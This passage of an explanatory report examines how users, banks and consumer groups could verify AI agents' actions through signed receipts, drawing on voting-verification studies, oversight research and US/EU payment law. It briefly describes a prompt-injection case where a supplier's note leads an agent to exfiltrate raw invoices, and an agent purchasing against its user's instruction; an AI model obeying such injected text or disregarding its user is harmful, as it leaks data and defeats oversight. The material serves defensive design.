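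Estonia has the longest record of online checking. After voting on a computer, a voter can use a phone app to confirm that the vote reached the server unchanged. Voters have half an hour to do this and must install the app before they start voting, according to *Checking of an i-vote* on the national election site, Valimised.ee. In the 2024 European election, nearly 10% of online voters checked, the highest rate up to then, according to *I-voting* by RIA, the state agency that runs the vote-collection server. Valimised.ee's summary of the October 2025 local elections doesn't include the share of online votes that voters checked.

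### What people think a check is for

People are less likely to check a record properly if they misunderstand what it is. The Center for Civic Design's *How voters review and verify ballots* reports on a study in which researchers watched 35 people vote on ballot-marking devices and then interviewed them. Fewer than half realised that the printout was the vote officials would count. Some thought it was a receipt, and many thought the machine or "the cloud" already had their vote. Most trusted the printer to be accurate, as they would a printer at home.

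*Secure and Verifiable Electronic Voting in Practice* (Burton, Culnane and Schneider, 2018) reports a survey of people who used Victoria's electronic voting system in 2014. More than half wrongly believed that their receipt revealed their vote, although it had no candidates' names on it. About 40% said they were likely to look up their receipt online, but people looked up only about 150 receipts, or 13% of the votes. The researchers had hoped that voters who distrusted electronic voting would check more often, but the survey found no sign of this.

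The gap between 40% and 13% is a reason to be wary of surveys that ask users whether they would check an agent's receipts.

People do worse with more complicated features. The voting system *Selene* gives each voter a secret tracking number for finding their vote in the published results. A voter under pressure from a vote buyer can show the buyer a false number that points to someone else's vote. *Intelligo ut Confido* (Zollinger, Rønne and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a game played by 300 people in Britain. A pretend vote buyer offered participants 70 pence for a tracking number that showed the vote the buyer wanted, and they would get 30 pence for keeping their own choice. The best strategy was to vote as they pleased and send the buyer a false number, but only 54 people did so, even though everyone had practised making one.

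That 18% probably understates how many understood the feature, because some participants refused on principle to deal with a vote buyer. But the system's usability score was only 49 out of 100, and participants mentioned confusion more than any other feeling. Those who used the feature as intended trusted the system somewhat more than the others did.

A user who has to choose between an ordinary signature and a designated-verifier signature, as described in the previous section, is in much the same position as Selene's participants but has less reason to pay attention. Sensible defaults would probably protect more people than asking each user to choose.

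### People who oversee agents

Agents already ask for a lot of users' attention, mostly by requesting permission before they act. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) questioned 16 people before testing a new permission system. Only 3 said they read agents' permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" simply to make the prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports about agents and files and found that weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't explain what the action would do. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but a user who approves it allows whatever that file contains to run.

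*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of trust. Software practitioners who kept approving requests may have been tired or in a hurry, so a system that learns from their past approvals could grant permissions they never wanted.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of what to display. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

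Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
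| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last screen showed the user's original words, the exact file and recipient, and one sentence explaining that the attachment came from the raw invoices. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The gain from arranging those facts better is uncertain, because the adjusted results were compatible with anything from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The volunteers had nothing else to do for 20 minutes, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe. Someone who sees one unsafe request in several hundred would probably miss more than a quarter of the unsafe ones.

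A log that is easier to use can also mislead people. Hossain and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), in which a better display of an agent's steps helped people find errors faster but made them more confident when they were wrong. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that people who supervised an agent fell for fewer manipulative web pages in 14 of 16 tasks, but supervising took more effort and narrowed their attention, so they were less aware of the manipulation around them.

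Reviews after the work is done have similar problems. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty programs. Participants readily found faults that made a check fail visibly, but when the checks passed anyway, they often missed the fault and remained confident that they had reviewed the work properly. One person in the team's earlier interviews said they rarely looked at what an agent was doing "unless it is not working".

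None of these studies gave ordinary users signed receipts from an agent. A signature might make people more careful, but it could equally discourage them from reading further by seeming like a mark of approval, as the passing tests did. The Bybit theft is a warning because the signers had the real transaction on their devices and still approved it.

### The odds of catching an alteration

Low rates of checking can be enough to protect an election. If voters catch each altered record with probability *p*, they miss all of *f* altered records with probability (1 − *p*)^*f*. The chance that they catch at least one is therefore

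1 − (1 − *p*)^*f*.

The table applies this to three rates from the Ann Arbor experiment.

| Chance of catching each alteration | 1 altered | 3 altered | 10 altered | 30 altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% (no help) | 6.6% | 19% | 49% | 87% |
| 14% (reminder after printing) | 14% | 36% | 78% | 99% |
| 73% (reminder, and kept to the list) | 73% | 98% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Burton and colleagues use the same reasoning for Victoria. The closest race there had a margin of 41 votes, so a cheat would have had to switch at least 21. If voters looked up 13.4% of receipts, the chance of catching at least one of 21 alterations was about 95%. (The example is somewhat artificial. With 1,121 electronic votes across 88 districts, the average district had only about 13, so there may not have been 21 to switch.)

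The formula holds only if the checks are independent and the cheat can't tell who will check, and neither is certain. Bernhard and colleagues point out that a voting machine could be rigged to target voters who leave races blank or who use large text or audio, because they may be less likely to notice a change. An agent's operator has far more information about its customers than a voting machine has about voters, including who opens their order history and who has never complained. It helps if users fetch their receipts from somewhere the operator can't observe.

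The formula also treats one catch as enough, which is true only if other people believe it. As in Victoria, a voter can't prove what they entered on the screen, and five participants in Ann Arbor who noticed the change thought they might have made the mistake themselves. Officials therefore have to wait for a number of complaints. If the winning margin is *m*, and voters catch and correct a fraction *d* of the altered ballots, then the share of voters who complain about an attack just large enough to change the result is

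*m* × *d* / (2 × (1 − *d*)).

With a margin of 0.5% and the 6.6% detection rate, fewer than 1 voter in 5,000 would complain, and officials could easily attribute those complaints to human error. If officials investigate only when 1% of voters complain, voters would need to catch more than 80% of the alterations.

Signed receipts could greatly reduce the number of people who need to check before somebody can act. If a shop's receipt shows an order for two shirts but the user's signed mandate allows only one, anyone can verify both documents, so a single complaint is strong evidence.

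### One user and many users

Detection is more likely in elections under this formula because changing a result usually takes many altered votes. A single action can harm an agent's user, so *f* is 1 and the chance of catching the problem is *p*. If *p* is 6.6%, the user would miss the problem about 14 times out of 15.

Pooling reports helps when the same fault affects many people. Suppose an update causes an agent to accept a $4 "service fee" on orders for 2,000 users. If each has a 1% chance of noticing, about 20 will, and the chance that nobody does is about 2 in a billion. Those who notice may each think $4 isn't worth pursuing, or that they agreed to it. If their reports reach the same consumer group, the group can see the pattern and demand refunds for all 2,000.

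For this to work, the group must be able to verify the reports, or a competitor could flood it with false ones. Users must also be willing to share their receipts. The selective disclosure described in the previous section would let them reveal the fee, the date and the agent while hiding what they bought.

A consumer group could also check a random sample of receipts without waiting for complaints. If 1% of an agent's actions went wrong in a way that receipts reveal, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. At a rate of 0.1%, the group would need about 3,000 for the same chance. Sampling can show with relatively few checks whether an agent is generally reliable, but it would leave most affected users unaware that anything had gone wrong.

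Pooling users' receipts does little to catch mistakes that affect only one person. If an agent enters the wrong date of birth on a visa application, no other user's receipts will show it.

### Letting software do the checking

For an individual user, then, something has to check every receipt, and the studies suggest that it shouldn't be the user. Software can do most of it, because many of the comparisons are exact. It could run on the user's phone, separately from the agent, and stay silent unless it found one of these mismatches:

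| Mismatch | Example | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A receipt exceeds the mandate | The mandate allows one shirt and the receipt shows two | The agent made a mistake, or the shop failed to check the mandate |
| A receipt has no mandate | A shop the user has never heard of accepted an order | Someone tricked the agent, or the user placed the order personally |
| The agent reports an action without a receipt | "I cancelled the hotel" | The agent never sent the request, or the hotel doesn't sign receipts |
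| A charge has no receipt | The bank shows $39 that no receipt explains | The agent bought something outside the receipt system |
| The mandate expires without a result | The rent was due on Friday and no receipt arrived | The payment failed, or the receipt is late |

The cases in the third and fourth rows would be common as long as few services sign receipts. To avoid constant alerts, the software would need information on which services normally issue receipts.

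False alarms could make automatic checking useless. Suppose an agent produces 50 receipts a day, of which 1 in 500 shows a real problem, and the software wrongly flags 4% of the rest, the rate at which Basu's system flagged correct responses. The user would get about two false alarms a day and one real alarm every ten days. Roughly 20 of every 21 alerts would be wrong, and most people would soon turn them off. Comparing amounts, payees and product numbers should produce far fewer false alarms than judging whether an email has the right tone, so it may be best to limit alerts to mismatches in details like these and put everything else in a summary.

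Automatic checks also miss things. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built to trace where data came from caught 89.2% of 120 rule violations and missed about one in nine. When it could also block actions, the share of unsafe actions that one agent completed fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. None of the four screens tested with human reviewers did as well, though the two tests aren't directly comparable.

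### What to put in front of the user

Some actions still need a person's judgment, because software can't tell, for example, whether the user would like a particular shirt. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested approval policies on simulated users who became more careless with each prompt, and found that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are important. Designers of coding agents have gone furthest in cutting prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude Code asked for permission 84% less often when it could act freely inside a *sandbox*, a sealed-off part of the computer. Purchases and messages can't be sealed off like this, so the software has to decide when to ask based on the possible consequences.

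The two most useful measures are probably how much is at stake and whether the user can still undo the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action is recoverable, and the same information would be useful in a summary of receipts. A week's summary might look like this:

| | Actions | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| **Check today** | Hotel in Lisbon, $640 | Cancel free of charge until 18:00 |
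| **Check this week** | Two shirts and a kettle, $97 in total | Return within 30 days |
| **Can't be undone** | Notice to landlord, sent Tuesday at 09:14 | Read the text that the agent sent |
| **No action needed** | 212 searches, 31 emails read | |

The order reflects the finding from Ann Arbor that a reminder works when the person can still act on it. An alert about the hotel is much more useful at noon than at seven in the evening. The notice to the landlord doesn't belong here, since the user should have approved it before the agent sent it, as with the drafts discussed in the section on elections.

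The table also leaves out the most effective aid in the voting experiments, which was a list of what the person had meant to choose. The summary should show the user's own request, word for word, next to "two shirts and a kettle". If the user had asked for one shirt, they could then see the problem without remembering what they said on Monday.

If the software alerts the user only to purchases above $200, an attacker who controls the agent can avoid an alert by making ten purchases of $190. Adding up the amounts by shop and by week would catch this, and the prepaid card mentioned earlier would limit the loss because it runs out. The user may also come to rely on the "no action needed" row and miss a leak of private data, which would probably appear there because reading and forwarding emails costs no money.

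### Banks and consumer groups as checkers

Many users won't install checking software, and some couldn't set it up. A bank could check for them. It already sees the payments and watches for fraud, and customers are used to getting messages from it. If it also received the mandate and the shop's receipt, it could compare them with the payment before the money left the account. But the bank would learn what its customers buy as well as where, and it would know nothing about emails, bookings or forms. It also has its own interest in disputes, since it may avoid paying a refund if a mandate appears to cover the purchase.

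A consumer group has fewer conflicts of this kind and could check every sort of action, but it would need money and access to people's receipts. As a compromise, the group could write and maintain the software while the receipts stay on the user's phone. The phone would send the group only the mismatches the user agreed to share.

### Who checks the checker?

A user who hands the work to a checker must trust the checker too. If the operator supplies the checking software, the user still has only the operator's word that everything is fine. Even a checker made in good faith can fail unnoticed, as all five programs did when Toraman tested them with faulty receipts.

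That experiment also suggests a remedy. A consumer group could regularly give a checker receipts with known faults, such as a wrong amount or an impossible date, and publish how many the checker caught. Unlike a test purchase, a test receipt costs nothing and doesn't bother a shop. The test receipts would need valid signatures from participating services so that the checker couldn't recognise them as tests.

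Another advantage of signed receipts is that anyone can repeat the check. Two programs that compare the same receipt with the same mandate should get the same answer, and if they don't, at least one is wrong. The user's phone could run one program and the bank another. If each misses 10.8% of problems, as the monitor in the invoice study did, and their failures are unrelated, both will miss only about 1.2%. If they miss the same problems, for instance because both rely on the same software library, the second program adds nothing.

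Shared software also makes checking by many users less effective. Thirty people who each check their own receipts may catch a fraud that any one of them would miss. But if they all use the same app, they have in effect a single check, and an attacker who gets past it for one user gets past it for all thirty.

A lack of alerts from a checker is ambiguous too, because a program that has crashed also sends none. A short weekly message, such as "checked 246 receipts, found no mismatches", would at least show that the checker was running. If the count is only 12 in a week when the user knows the agent was busy, something is wrong.

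These measures still require some trust, but they spread it across parties who would all have to fail in the same way at the same time for a check to go wrong. Repeating a check helps little when the comparison needs judgement, so the user has to decide.

### Lost keys

All of these checks assume that the user still has their keys, but even experts lose keys. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional body for cryptographers, held its 2025 leadership election on Helios, the web-based voting system described earlier. Decrypting the result required three key parts, each held by a different trustee. One trustee permanently lost their part, so nobody could read the result and the IACR had to hold the election again, this time with a rule that any two of the three trustees could decrypt it.

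The original rule required all three trustees' parts, so even two corrupt trustees couldn't read the votes early. But if one trustee accidentally lost their part, nobody could read the votes at all. If each trustee has a 5% chance of losing their part, and the losses are independent, an election that needs all three parts fails about 14% of the time, compared with about 0.7% for one that needs any two.

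An agent's user who loses a key is worse off than the IACR was, because the user can't repeat a year of purchases. What the user loses depends on which key is lost.

| User's key | If the user loses it | If someone steals it |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key for mandates | They can't approve new actions until they register a new key; old mandates remain valid evidence | The thief can approve purchases in the user's name |
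| Decryption key for receipts | They can't read any receipt encrypted to that key | The thief can read the receipts but can't forge any |

A signing key is easy to replace, and it's safest to keep only one copy, on a device it can't be copied from. When the user gets a new phone, the bank or wallet company can vouch for a new key and cancel the old one. But the user should have a backup of the decryption key, because the receipts in a public log are useless without it.

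A user can back up a key without storing a complete copy that someone could steal. *Secret sharing* splits the key into three parts, any two of which are enough to recover it, as the IACR's new rule requires. In the earlier example with small numbers, the secret key is 7. The user's phone picks a random number, say 4, and adds it to the key once for the first part, twice for the second and three times for the third, taking remainders after dividing by 23. The parts are 11, 15 and 19. Someone with the first and third parts can see that the numbers rise by 8 in two steps, or 4 per step, and subtract 4 from 11 to get the key, 7. The first part alone reveals nothing about the key, because every possible key from 0 to 22 would produce 11 with some choice of random number.

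The user might keep one part of the key on their phone and give the others to their bank and a relative. If the phone is lost, the bank and the relative can restore the key together. They could also do so without asking the user, and read everything. For someone with a controlling partner, the choice of relative matters more than the mathematics of splitting the key. The user would also need a reliable way to prove who they are when they ask for the parts back, or a thief could recover the key the same way.

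The operator is a convenient place to back up the decryption key, since it already has the user's account and a working password reset. The risk is smaller than it sounds, because the operator could read the receipts, most of which describe actions it already knows about, but couldn't forge them. It should never hold the only backup, because it could then claim to have lost the key when a dispute began. The operator should not hold any copy of the signing key.

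Users could also limit the damage by switching to a new decryption key every year. Losing a key would then make at most one year's receipts unreadable, and destroying an old key would erase that year's receipts without affecting the rest. More simply, the user's software could decrypt each receipt as it arrives and save a readable copy. In Figuera's protocol the service signs the encrypted version, so the software would also have to save whatever a bank needs to confirm that the readable copy matches it.

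## Who would have to issue receipts, and how would they help in a dispute?

Backups and checking software are of little use to someone whose shops and banks never issue receipts. Signing a receipt takes only about half a millisecond, but a service would also have to protect a signing key, connect the receipts to its order system and answer customers' questions about them. The receipts might also give customers evidence of the service's mistakes.

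Figuera's protocol, Sello, had no adopters in 2026. Figuera concedes that services had no reason to use it, because no law required receipts and customers weren't asking for them. Figuera hopes that services with receipts might eventually charge higher prices because customers trust them more. That seems unlikely for everyday shopping, because few people check the records they already get. Payment rules and laws seem more likely to get services to issue receipts.

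### What could persuade services

Shops might issue receipts to avoid disputed charges. Chargebacks911, a company that handles these disputes for shops, warns that many will start when customers don't recognise a charge their agent made weeks earlier, according to TechRound. A line in the customer's banking app such as "one blue shirt, ordered by your agent on Tuesday" could prevent some of these disputes.

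Whether receipts save a shop money depends on its size. Suppose a shop gets 200,000 orders a year from agents, and 0.5% lead to disputes that each cost it $50 in lost goods, fees and staff time. That is 1,000 disputes, costing $50,000 a year. If receipts cost $20,000 a year to run, they must prevent 400 disputes a year, or 40%, to break even. If a sales platform could sign receipts for 1,000 small shops at the same total cost, each shop's share would be $20 a year, and one prevented dispute every two and a half years would cover it.

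However, much of the saving may come from mandates, since the shop's own signature mainly helps the customer. A shop that wants to win disputes therefore has a stronger reason to collect mandates than to issue receipts.

Payment networks could let a shop rely on a mandate in a dispute only if the shop had sent the user a signed receipt. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing from a US law firm, Visa already requires companies that let users order through agents to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce the user's limits and keep records of each transaction. These records come from the agent's side, so they are no more independent than other operator records.

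Card networks have changed shops' behaviour this way before. In October 2015, US networks began making shops without chip readers pay for some counterfeit-card fraud that banks had previously covered. This gave shops a financial reason to buy the readers, although no law required them to.

Browsers are another precedent. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected newly issued website certificates that lack proof of logging, showing visitors a warning instead of the site. Certificate authorities log their certificates because few customers would want one that Chrome rejects. A handful of card networks and wallet companies might be able to require receipts in the same way that a handful of browser makers could require logging across the whole web.

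Card networks could require receipts by holding the money until the shop signs one, as in the fair exchange arrangement described earlier. Card payments already allow time for this, because the customer's bank approves the charge at checkout but the shop usually gets the money a day or more later. Figuera also suggests tying receipts to payment.

That would not help with emails, appointments and forms. Large customers could help with some of these, though none is likely to negotiate with a landlord's mail provider. A company that books 50,000 hotel nights a year could demand signed confirmations of every booking and cancellation, and the hotel chain might then offer them to everyone, since it would already have built the system. A government could also order its own offices to sign receipts for the forms they receive.

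### The AI AGENT Act

A US bill, the AI AGENT Act, would give users a right to records from their agents. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, published a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. An analysis of the introduced version by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the same main duties as the draft.

The U.S. Senate's draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* is mainly about competition. It would require online platforms with more than 50 million US customers to let people use agents of their choice on the platform. Operators of these agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. An agent would have to keep "real-time records of actions taken on the user's behalf" and give them to the user on request.

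The bill does not require these records to be independently verifiable. It doesn't mention signatures or require the platform or the shop to supply its own record. An ordinary log that the operator can edit would apparently be enough. Luitel writes in Fortune that the bill would not expressly require evidence connecting the user's instruction to the records of the retailer and the payment service.

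The draft also sets no minimum period for keeping records, and it exempts any that the user has told the agent to delete. This protects people who don't want a permanent history of their clinic visits. But an operator that had lost an embarrassing record could claim that the user had asked to delete it. Requiring a signed deletion request would make such a false claim harder. Users might also delete records and later find that they needed them.

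The bill gives the technical work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, NIST would have to identify open protocols, or publish model standards, for several tasks, including verifying what a user has authorised and creating "auditable records" of what agents do. The draft doesn't define "auditable", so NIST could choose service-signed receipts or just a log format that auditors can read. The draft also doesn't require agents to follow NIST's standards, though the FTC's regulations might.

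NIST's existing work may not help much. Luitel notes that NIST's February 2026 concept paper on agents' identity and permissions starts with agents inside organisations and leaves those from untrusted outside sources for later. A customer's agent comes from outside the shop, so it would fall into the second group.

In its case for the bill, Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) argues that an agent that can open someone's email and use their credit card must act in a "fiduciary-like manner", meaning that it must put the user's interests first. The bill would forbid an agent to act against the user's directions, so buying the shirt would have been a violation. The operator couldn't avoid these duties through its terms of service. The FTC could fine operators for violations, counting each affected user separately. Users could complain to the FTC, but the bill doesn't give them a right to sue.

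Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, argues in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026) that nobody can yet produce reliable records of what an agent did and why, partly because a model's stated reasoning may not be the real explanation for its actions. This objection is much stronger for the "why" than for the "what". A shop can sign a receipt for the order it received without knowing why the agent placed it. Goodman also thinks the law could push the technology forward if the government had the capacity. However, the FTC may be less independent than the bill assumes, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the president can fire the heads of such agencies.

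Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't settle who pays for mistakes. It doesn't define when an agent can legally commit the user to a purchase, or who pays if the agent acts without permission. It would set up a group of federal agencies to study fraud and mistakes by agents, but the group's task in the draft is to prevent harm to businesses and the government, with no mention of users.

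The bill could do more for users with a fairly small change. Large platforms would already have to build an entrance for agents, and Congress could also require them to return a signed receipt for each request made through it. The duty would then fall on a party that can provide independent evidence. The requirement still wouldn't cover Corner Shirts, which has far fewer than 50 million customers.

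The bill is unlikely to become law in its current form. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee with Warner as its only listed sponsor, and there is no sign that it has moved since. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, although Warner could introduce it again.

### Records that the law already requires

Figuera suggests that the EU's AI Act could lead services to adopt receipts, because the Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. Developers of these systems and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, so a shopping agent would probably fall outside it.

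Even for high-risk systems, the logging rules give regulators access to the logs but don't give the people affected by the system the same right. Someone might still get their own personal data from a log through a GDPR request. The logging rules also don't require anyone to sign the logs. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the high-risk rules, including those on logging, from August 2026 to December 2027 for most systems, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

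The EU's digital identity wallet is closer to what an agent's user needs. By the end of 2026, EU countries must offer their residents this app, which lets them prove things like their identity or age. The wallet must keep a log showing the user which companies requested data and what it shared with them. If a user approved an agent's mandate in the wallet, the log might show that approval. But only the wallet writes to the log, so the log would not show whether the shop accepted the order or sent a shirt.

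In the US, Regulation E covers electronic payments from bank accounts, including debit card payments. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.9 Receipts at electronic terminals; periodic statements* entitles people to a receipt when they pay at a terminal, such as a cash machine or a shop's card reader. The receipt has to show the amount, the date, the account and, where relevant, who got the money. It also counts as prima facie proof of payment, meaning it is enough unless someone produces evidence against it. An unsigned paper receipt can therefore have legal weight if a rule provides for it.

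Purchases by agents mostly fall outside this rule. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, banks don't owe a terminal receipt for a payment made by telephone or with home banking equipment, and an agent's online order is probably closer to these than to a payment at a card reader. The user would still get a statement, normally once a month, showing the amount, date and payee but not what was bought.

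Terminal receipts are also optional for payments of $15 or less. When the Federal Reserve Board proposed this exception, it cited the cost of issuing receipts and argued that people were less likely to keep them for small purchases. A law on agent receipts might need a similar exception for trivial actions, but an exception based only on price would also cover a $4 fee that an agent accepted on behalf of 2,000 people.

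| Rule | Who makes the record | Can the user see it? | Is it independent of the agent's operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act (proposed) | The agent | Yes, on request | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The AI system | Not under the logging rules | No |
| EU identity wallet | The wallet | Yes | Yes, if another company runs the agent |
| US terminal receipt | The bank, often through the shop | Yes | Yes |
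| US account statement | The bank | Yes | Yes |

### Was the shirt an unauthorised purchase?

No law in force in the US, EU or UK in November 2026 was written for purchases by agents, according to Chargeflow (2026), which sells software for handling disputed charges. Banks have to apply older rules, and in the US the outcome may depend on which card the agent used.

Suppose the agent charged the unwanted $29 shirt to a credit card and the shop has refused a refund. A dispute would then go roughly as follows:

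1. The user writes to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. They don't have to pay the disputed $29 while the issuer investigates.
2. The issuer reverses the payment through the card network and asks the shop for evidence.
3. The shop sends its order record, which shows a valid access token and the user's saved card.
4. The issuer decides within two billing cycles, and no later than 90 days after getting the letter.

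The user could claim the purchase was unauthorised. Under Regulation Z, the US rule for credit cards, a purchase counts as authorised if whoever made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority depends on what the user's conduct led others to believe. This user had connected the agent to their shop account, and the shop never saw the instruction not to buy. Goodwin thinks the standard arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions, so this claim would probably fail.

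Regulation Z also lets customers dispute goods that they did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. A user who refused the parcel would have a better chance with this claim, and in practice the shop would bear the loss. Goodwin warns that customers who simply regret a purchase may misuse this rule.

The consumer's position is worse with a debit card. Under Regulation E, as reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, a payment is unauthorised only if someone else made it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. The definition excludes payments by a person the consumer gave the card details to, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. A "person" can be an organisation, so the exclusion probably applies to the agent's operator. Goodwin concludes that the law presumes the payment was authorised even if the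 agent did something the user never intended.

Some bank lawyers are less confident. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, asks whether a bank might have to pay if an agent orders 260 chicken nuggets, and whether the customer could claim that someone had tricked them into giving the agent their card details. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021) supports part of this argument, because it treats card details obtained by fraud as if the customer had never handed them over. That would protect someone who installed a fake agent designed to steal card numbers, but probably not someone who chose a genuine agent that later made a mistake.

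Whether a payment counts as unauthorised matters more for larger purchases. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) says a customer's loss from unauthorised payments is usually limited to $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards, if the customer notifies the bank in time. If an agent books an unwanted $640 hotel room on a credit card, the user loses at most $50 if the booking counts as unauthorised, but may lose the whole $640 if it doesn't.

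Regulation E also covers prepaid cards, so a user who gives the agent its own prepaid card has weaker grounds for a refund than with a credit card.

In the EU, the shirt might never lead to a dispute with the bank, because consumers can usually return an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. This right doesn't cover hotel rooms or concert tickets for a particular date, which are among the more expensive things an agent might buy by mistake.

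### Who has to prove what

In a US lawsuit over a card payment that the user says was unauthorised, the bank or card issuer has to prove that the payment was authorised. This may not help the user in the shirt case, because the bank may only need to prove that the user gave the agent access to the card, which nobody disputes.

A dispute with the agent's operator is different. Goodwin says the payment laws don't settle these cases, so courts would have to look at what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. The user would normally have to prove that the agent disobeyed, and the operator may have the only copy of the instruction. Each of the following documents could help with a different part of the case:

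| Document | What it could prove | Whom it would help |
|---|---|---|
| The original instruction, signed or saved with proof | The user said not to buy | The user, against the operator |
| Signed mandate | The limits that someone signed for the user | The user if the order exceeded them, otherwise the shop |
| Service-signed receipt | What the shop accepted, when, and with which agent's token | The user, if the operator denies the order or the shop later changes it |
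| Bank's signed reply to a cancellation notice | The bank knew that the agent no longer had permission | The user, against the bank |

A mandate would help most if card networks required one for every agent purchase. The shop in the shirt case would have no mandate to show, so the network could make it return the $29.

The service-signed receipt could work against the user in a debit card dispute. If it identifies the user's own agent, it rules out a thief, and the bank can reply that the customer gave this agent the card. The same receipt would help the user in a claim against the operator, because it proves that the agent placed an order after the user had told it not to. The user may therefore be better off pursuing the operator than the bank, although few people would go to court over $29.

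Some disputes would be hard to settle even with perfect records. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight within all the user's limits but leaves one hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck the bags. The airline's receipt would prove which flights the agent booked, but a court would still have to decide whether the request implied "a flight I can actually catch".

If an operator can't produce records it had a duty to keep, the law could presume that the user's account of the instruction is correct. Operators would then have a reason to store the records safely. The AI AGENT Act contains no such presumption.

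### "You signed it"

A company can also use a valid mandate against the user by pointing out that they signed it. The user would then have to explain how a genuine signature could be misleading, which is hard without technical help.

In Britain's Post Office scandal, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices of crimes such as theft and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, in cases that relied on a faulty accounting system called Horizon. The courts presumed that the computer was working properly, and the defendants had little access to the data they needed to show otherwise. Signatures would not have fixed this, because the system could have signed the wrong totals.

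How much a signature hurts the user depends on the liability rules. Goodwin explains that under US law on wire transfers and business payments, the customer is generally bound by even an unauthorised payment if the bank followed, in good faith, a reasonable security procedure they had agreed on. EU law on consumer payments protects the customer much more. The payment company has to prove that the customer approved a disputed payment, and a record that someone used the customer's card or app isn't necessarily enough.

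A law on agents could follow the EU approach. For instance, a mandate signed with the operator's key might not count against the user at all, and a company that relied on a mandate might have to prove what the user's screen showed. Wallet companies would then have a reason to save a copy of the screen, which AP2 doesn't require.

If mandates never counted against users, though, shops would have little reason to accept them. One way round this is to let the shop rely on the signature and keep the money when the order matches a valid mandate, but make the operator refund the user if the agent didn't follow the original instruction. Some users would falsely claim that their agent hadn't followed it, so the operator would want a reliable record of the instruction as much as the user would.

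According to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*, American Express has made a similar commitment to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network. This could help a cardholder whose agent bought the shirt, but the cardholder might first have to show that the purchase was an error. The best evidence would again be the instruction not to buy.
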